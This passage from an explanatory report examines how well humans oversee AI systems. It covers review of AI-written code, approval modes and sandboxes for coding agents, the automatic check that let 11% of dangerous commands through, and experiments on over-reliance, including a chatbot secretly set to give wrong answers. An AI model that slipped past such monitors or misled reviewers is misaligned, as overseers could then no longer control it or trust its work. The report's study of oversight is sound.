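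*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those with no trace of AI. People reviewed AI-written changes somewhat less often than others, but that gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that teams merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, although pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments.

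*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests that a person wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Some open-source projects have only one active maintainer, though, so there may have been nobody else to review the code.

### The disputed sign-off rule at Amazon

One response to thin review is to require a more experienced reviewer. After Amazon's shopping site and app failed for many customers in early March 2026, the Financial Times reported from internal emails and documents that the company's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes (relayed in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*).

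Amazon denies introducing such a rule and calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools "false". It says that AI-written code caused none of the recent incidents and that only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw an earlier version of a meeting document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and a later version without those words. Managers may have planned the rule and then dropped it. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes it as one of the measures that an executive's email said the meeting would introduce.

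On 12 March NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon had then introduced a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of its most important retail systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the reset applied to all changes, whether or not an engineer had used AI. Amazon does not appear to have published figures on whether outages became rarer, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra reviews helped.

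Requiring senior approval based on how important a system is seems better than requiring it whenever AI helped. Under an AI-based rule, nearly every change at the company that He and colleagues studied would have needed senior approval by April 2026. On a hypothetical team there with eight junior engineers and two senior ones, if each junior submitted 44 pull requests a month, each senior would have about nine to review a day. At 20 minutes per review, that would take three hours of every working day, compared with less than an hour and a half at the old rate, and the seniors would soon be approving changes without reading them.

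Seniority would also have helped with the wiki mistake only if the senior engineer happened to know the page was out of date. Deleting or correcting the page would protect everyone who relied on it.

### Can a better interface keep reviewers attentive?

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. An agent could finish a sensible unit of work before presenting it, so that the engineer judges related actions together. She could write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, move people between tasks, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment was much like this last remedy. A company could run the same test on its own engineers, but the paper warns that managers might use the results to judge performance.

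The paper does not test these remedies. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried some interface changes over a longer period, though with university tutors instead of engineers. Eight tutors on a statistics course each had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. They found the work repetitive and could not see whether their feedback changed anything.

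After about two months the researchers added six features, which the tutors used for roughly three weeks. The tutors most liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a shared page where they could show one another interesting cases. They also liked getting comments on their own feedback, but wanted them more often. The researchers changed the assistant's instructions once in response to the tutors' feedback, but the tutors still doubted that their work mattered.

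The tutors also disagreed about what made a good answer from the assistant, and one noticed having judged similar conversations in opposite ways. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can reveal such disagreements but that somebody in charge has to set the standard. Engineers have an easier time because a team can write tests that define what the code must do, and a reviewer who asks for a correction can check whether it was made.

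The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. It involved only eight people over three weeks, so it offers ideas to try in a code-review tool without showing that those ideas would work.

### Three ways to divide the decisions

An engineer can approve every action, approve only the risky ones, or set limits before the agent starts.

| Arrangement | What the engineer decides | What can go wrong |
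|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Whether each edit and command may go ahead | She stops reading the requests |
| Approve only risky actions | What to do about the few that reach her | The check lets a dangerous action through |
| Set limits in advance | What the agent may touch at all | The limits are too loose, or miss a case |

Approving every action gives the engineer the most formal control. This suits a short, delicate job, such as repairing a live database with six commands, because she can read six requests properly. Over a long afternoon of requests, she ends up approving actions without properly reading them.

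Asking engineers to approve only risky actions makes each request more informative, but someone or something else has to decide which actions are risky. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check decides. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The engineer no longer reviews most actions and has to accept the check's mistakes. In Anthropic's test, the check let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

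By setting limits in advance, the engineer can decide once, with time to think, much as the base commander did for her air defences. She can run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where it can't reach other files or the internet, or give it a password that lets it read the customer database but not change it. The agent then can't delete the orders, however tired she is. Setting up the limits takes work, since each new task may need something they forbid.

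People often set poor limits on what an agent may do without approval. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules allowed any Python program. Such a rule is broader than it sounds, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes every file it can reach. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules this broad.

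Poor limits on access also seem to have contributed to an earlier Amazon incident. In December 2025, part of the company's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours. GeekWire reported that people who spoke to the Financial Times linked the interruption to engineers' use of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause trouble with any tool. Both accounts could be right, since an agent can only do damage where somebody has given it access. Amazon later required a colleague's review for access to its live systems.

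No limit on an agent's actions will catch the wrong discount formula, because the engineer asked the agent to edit the checkout code. Somebody still has to read the finished change, or at least write a test that applies a discount code twice. It is therefore sensible for engineers to set firm limits on actions that nobody could undo, let the automatic check handle routine commands, and spend the time saved reviewing code that handles money or personal data.

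Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story that also serves as advertising, describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding and runs three or four sessions at once. But when the agent reviews colleagues' pull requests for him, he goes back to checking each one himself. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

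## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors, and who is blamed when they do not

Radiologists, recruiters and software engineers all let AI errors through in the experiments described so far, but each experiment covered one kind of work. Other researchers have tested people on many kinds of task, from identifying birds to solving puzzles, to find out when people improve on the software and when they make the result worse.

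### People with AI, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the arrangements tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score 6.4 points more than people alone and 2.3 points less than the better of people alone and AI alone.

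The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 4.6 points on the same scale. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person cost 5.4 points. One group of experiments shows the contrast well, because it used the same design and equally accurate software for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
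|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. They did not test this, but it would explain why the judge in Dane County, who knew things the risk score left out, did better than the score's recommendations.

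The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations showed a performance loss when people chose among fixed options, as most reviewers in this report do. They seemed to show a gain when people created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was small enough to be due to chance.

Most of these experiments predate the spread of chatbots. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI alone, with 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI scored 5.3 points more than people alone and 3.5 points less than the better of the two. That shortfall appears larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some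 mistakes probably remain.

Both analyses cover only what researchers chose to test. A caseworker may learn something by phone that is not in the file, and an experiment that gives her only the file will not measure that contribution.

### When review lowers accuracy

A competent reviewer can make good software's results worse. Review raises accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, that is, if (1 − *a*)*c* > *af*, where *a* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *c* is the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that she spoils.

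Suppose she corrects 30% of errors and spoils 1% of right answers. The table follows 10,000 decisions.

| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99% of the time | AI right 99% of the time, reviewer sees 500 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 150 | 30 | 18 |
| Right answers she spoils | 95 | 99 | 4 |
| Errors after review | 445 | 169 | 86 |
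| Accuracy after review | 95.55% | 98.31% | 99.14% |

The reviewer slightly improves the weaker AI's results and makes the stronger AI's results clearly worse. She is equally skilled in both cases, but the stronger AI leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. At these rates, she stops helping once the AI is right about 96.8% of the time. To improve on the AI that is right 99% of the time, she would have to correct more than 99% of its errors or spoil fewer than one in 330 of its right answers.

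Her employer could also change which cases she sees. The last column shows the result if she reviews only the 500 decisions that the software marks as doubtful, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. Her review helps again, though she is no more skilled and does a twentieth of the work. But this works only if the software can identify the decisions it is likely to get wrong. The overconfident Air Force targeting model mentioned earlier could not have done that.

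The calculation treats her rates as fixed, but they may change as the AI improves. She may correct a smaller share of the remaining errors, because they are harder to spot or because a long run of right answers has made her less alert. She may also overrule the software less often, which would leave more of its right answers unchanged.

It also counts every mistake equally. With the AI that is right 99% of the time, full review corrects 30 errors and spoils 99 right answers, so it is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a spoiled right answer. If an officer wrongly rejects a real missile launcher as a target, the army may have to strike it a day later, whereas children die if she wrongly approves a school. A review that made the target list less accurate overall could therefore save many lives.

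The calculation also leaves out the value of having a person answer for each decision. A benefits office might reasonably accept a few more mistakes for that reason.

### Which errors people catch

To use the formula, an organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers correct and how many right answers they make wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. Each participant checked ten tables, but the researchers scored only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

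Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke the task's rules on which emissions to count, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Participants also rejected correct answers. The figure for the technology company BlackBerry was right, but about 79% of them rejected it. Recognising that it was right required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. An employer who measures only a reviewer's average performance could miss this weakness, because the same person may catch typing errors reliably but do more harm than good when checking figures that depend on accounting rules.

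Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures and let more errors through than the other half. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people correct AI less when correction takes effort. The experiment supports that claim, but the extra work did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, because participants who had to enter corrections also rejected fewer correct figures.

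This complicates the criticism of the Home Office's IPIC tool, which reportedly makes officials explain why they reject its recommendations but not why they accept them. The extra work may prevent some careless rejections as well as some justified ones. The requirement would still do more harm than good if wrongly accepting a recommendation to remove someone from the country is much more harmful than wrongly rejecting one.

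Participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors. People handled the later figures the same way whether the first three were all right or all wrong, which is surprising because Bengio and colleagues report that early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour. The task took about nine minutes on average, so the experiment could not show how reviewers perform over a long shift. It also had no group who worked without the AI's figures, so it could not show whether those figures made people less accurate.

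### Following wrong answers, with and without a time limit

Beck's participants had to check every answer, but most people who use a chatbot decide for themselves whether to consult it and whether to check its answers. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied these choices in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with 1,372 participants at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and online.

Participants answered seven questions from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Some participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation each time.

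In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of questions right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. They consulted it on just over half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. The chatbot also raised their confidence in their answers by almost 12 percentage points, even though it was wrong about half the time.

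The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without the chatbot. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer without working out their own. The evidence does not fully support that name, since a person can think about a persuasive wrong explanation and still believe it.

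In a second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each question and 257 had as long as they liked. Everyone could consult the chatbot on all but one question, which was placed at random. On that question, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. But the limit barely affected how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice (74.6% without a limit, 72.3% with one).

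More time therefore made people more accurate without making them more sceptical. This finding applies only partly to the 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets, because the puzzles contained everything needed to solve them and participants could use extra time only to think. Extra time probably helps more when a reviewer can look something up, such as a recent satellite image, provided that she doubts the software enough to look.

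Soldiers may be more sceptical of AI advice than most people. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified what they saw and then received advice. Members of the American public switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so 3.9% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with the 80% in the Wharton experiment, because the tasks differed and these participants had already given their own answer. The experiment also did not measure how often people overlooked something because the AI did not mention it.

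### Which remedies researchers have tested

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer has some of the best support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, reviews earlier experiments in which this reduced people's over-reliance. Deciding first gives the reviewer her own answer to compare with the software's, so she notices when they disagree and has to choose between them. It takes longer, because she has to do the whole task herself, and it doesn't help someone who can't form a view. She may also stick to a wrong first impression, as some of the doctors who gained so little from GPT-4 may have done.

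Explanations from AI have had mixed effects on people's decisions. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well people and AI did together. In their 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. This does not show that they got better at rejecting wrong answers, since a good explanation can also persuade people to accept right ones. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it because checking the answer was much easier than solving the problem. If software recommends removing a man from the country and links to the paragraph of his file that it relied on, an official can check that paragraph in a minute. If the software reports only that 140 factors contributed to the recommendation, she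 has nothing specific to check.

In Beck's experiment, offering the most accurate 10% of participants a 75 pence bonus did not help on its own. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best. A bonus also doesn't give people knowledge they lack, such as an accounting rule.

Shaw and Nave got people to reject more of a chatbot's wrong advice by combining money with feedback. In their third experiment, 238 people received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in a group given neither money nor feedback. They also followed its right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong advice. Because they received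 the money and feedback together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

If feedback produced most of the effect, employers will find it hard to reproduce on the job, because a judge, for example, may never learn whether she was right. They could instead train reviewers on old cases with known outcomes. A hospital could give radiologists mammograms from women whose later diagnoses it knows, add some wrong AI suggestions, and tell each radiologist straight away what she missed. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", periodic tests of whether an organisation's staff depend too much on AI. They also warn that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so measures that make them do the work themselves will meet resistance.

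Another option is to divide the task between the person and the software. In the 2026 analysis, this arrangement was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and better than whichever of the two did best alone. The earlier analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The idea deserves proper trials because it addresses the problem in the calculation by keeping people from intervening in the work the software does best.

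### Rules that assume review works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and others require the human's role to be meaningful. Green argued that they all rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can provide that oversight (quoted in Wilson and colleagues).

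Green also argued that such policies can do harm. An agency that wants to use an unreliable program can answer its critics by promising that an official will check every result. The promise makes the program easier to adopt without improving it, and if something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official. He called this "a loophole" through which agencies can avoid accountability.

The later evidence supports part of this. It gives good reason to doubt that reviewers will catch most errors, though the bird experiment shows that they sometimes catch a great many. The assumption holds only in some settings, and most of the policies do not require anyone to check whether it holds where they apply.

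To address this, Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and a democratic body would have to approve it. Under such a rule, the Home Office might have had to insert some wrong recommendations into a trial of IPIC and publish how many its officials rejected.

Requiring full public approval for every minor tool would be too slow, and the armed forces could not publish all their tests. In those cases, a regulator or an inspector with access to secret material could do the checking. The important part of Green's proposal is that before an agency relies on its reviewers, it has to show that they catch errors.

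### The responsibility gap

It seems unfair to blame a reviewer for an error she could not have caught. Some philosophers have argued that for certain machines it would be unfair to blame anyone. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He reasoned that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so its maker and operator can no longer predict what it will do and lack the control that would make blame fair.

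Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. He considered three candidates for blame and rejected each of them:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they could not foresee this particular choice.
- The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame her.
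- The machine chose the target, but punishing it would mean nothing because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because no one could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

The argument relies on nobody having been able to predict the particular attack, but people can foresee a risk without knowing when it will do harm. A company that releases a thousand delivery robots, and knows that one in a thousand will hit a pedestrian each year, can tell that somebody will probably be hurt, even though it cannot say who. If the risk was too high, or the company never measured it, the people who approved the release did something wrong when they approved it. By the same reasoning, the base commander was responsible for the limits she set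 at 18:00, hours before her air defences fired.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, and that the army should not deploy the weapon if nobody is willing to. Everyone would then know beforehand who must answer for the weapon's actions, and that person would have a strong reason to insist on tests.

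But a signature can establish only some kinds of responsibility. It can give the general a role, and the law can make her or her government pay compensation, but signing cannot make her deserve blame. If she tested the weapon thoroughly and set sensible limits, and it still killed civilians because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found, she may have to resign even though she did nothing wrong. An ambitious colonel might also sign for a weapon without knowing enough about it.

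A stricter approach than naming a responsible person is to require "tracing", which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as one condition of meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The colonel who signed without understanding the weapon would fail this condition, as would a reviewer who could reject a recommendation but had no way to know what it was based on.

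These replies leave a much smaller gap than Matthias and Sparrow thought there was. Even when everyone is careful, some harm will occur that nobody deserves blame for, as when a patient dies after an operation the surgeon performed well. We accept this in medicine partly because the hospital still has to explain what happened and look for ways to prevent it. An army or a company can owe the same explanation when nobody is to blame. Sparrow could answer that killing people in war needs a stronger justification than surgery, which a patient normally agrees to.

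Institutions often lose track of responsibility for reasons unrelated to machine learning. At Minab, an analyst's note about the site never reached the target database, and the Pentagon has not said who approved the strike. A more predictable program would not have fixed either problem.

### The moral crumple zone

Institutions also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who could have done little to prevent the error. Madeleine Elish compared human operators in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that an operator can absorb the blame when a technical system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

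One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The indicator in the control room showed only whether the valve had received an electrical signal, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although they were acting on what their instruments seemed to show.

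Blame is harder to assign in a later case, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but did not classify her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

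The safety driver bore some of the blame, since watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber had asked one person to stay alert for hours in a car that usually drove itself, a task people are known to do badly. Accident investigators criticised the company's safety culture as well as her inattention, yet only she faced a criminal penalty. People can object to how the legal system distributed the blame without thinking her innocent.

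The term "moral crumple zone" does not fit everyone who is blamed for a machine's mistake. For example, it does not fit the lawyer in the Flycatcher case, who had plenty of time to check his citations.

A company that can blame a reviewer for errors has less reason to fix its software or hire more staff. Even a reviewer who catches nothing can cost less than a lawsuit, which makes nominal review attractive. Courts and regulators can weaken this incentive by asking what the reviewer knew and could do before they ask whether she approved the decision.

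### How responsible overseers feel

Support systems make oversight easier by narrowing the choices, but they may also change how overseers see their role. *Don't blame me* describes an experiment in which 274 people each watched ten videos of a delivery drone in trouble, for example because a camera had broken. They had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions. An AI system blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last video the drone crashed whatever they did, and the researchers then asked the participants how responsible they felt.

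People with only one available action felt clearly less responsible than those with two, four or six, and there was no measurable difference among those three groups. The result suggests that a company can remove bad options without weakening its overseers' sense of responsibility, as long as it leaves them a real choice. Being able to reject every action did not seem to count as a real choice. Participants did so in only 44 of 2,800 decisions, and doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

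People with only one available action also made more correct decisions in the first nine videos, and made them faster. Narrowing the choice to four or two actions brought no measurable improvement. Allowing only one action was therefore the safest arrangement, even though overseers felt least responsible under it.

The experiment measured how participants judged themselves, so it cannot show how much a court, an employer or a victim's family would blame them. An overseer with one button might feel little responsibility for the crash and still lose her job over it. The participants were not professional drone operators, and nobody was hurt.

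Participants in every group treated the AI as about as responsible as its developer. Most philosophers would say that software cannot be responsible, and an overseer who thinks it can may assume that the software has already considered the ethics of a decision. Where the software leaves only one sensible action, the researchers question whether a rule should require a human overseer. The company could let the drone take that action by itself. Since the people who designed and approved this arrangement had months to think about it, compared with the overseer's seven seconds, the company could hold them responsible instead.
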